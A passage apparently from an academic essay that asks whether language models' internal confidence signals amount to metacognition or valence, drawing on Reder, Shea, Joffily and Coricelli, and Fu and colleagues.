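The best-supported parallel so far is with Reder's quick feeling of knowing. The features for known names arise without being asked for, depend on what the network has learned, and change later processing. It is less clear whether the network's own right and wrong answers shaped them. There is much less evidence that models monitor how a particular attempt is going and adjust their effort accordingly.

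A monkey that misjudges its memory may miss a reward, whereas a trained model ordinarily gains and loses nothing when it answers a question, and its parameters stay the same. But on Shea's approach, a signal's function depends on how it developed and how later processes use it, so training could give a signal the function of representing likely success even if the network has no needs. The network's lack of a stake is a better objection to the claim that the signal has valence.

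None of these studies tested for valence. A high yes/no score predicts success but doesn't show that success is good for the network. Joffily and Coricelli's definition would make valence too easy to find, because it applies to any system whose free energy falls, including their simulated slot-machine player. A more demanding test would look for a common signal that marks very different situations as better or worse and leads the network to seek or avoid them.

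A model might have even such a signal without feeling it. Fu and colleagues call their score "functional" to avoid implying subjective experience, and their experiments would give the same results whether or not the models had any. Asking a model what it feels would not help much, because it has learned to describe having a word on the tip of the tongue from people's descriptions of their feelings.
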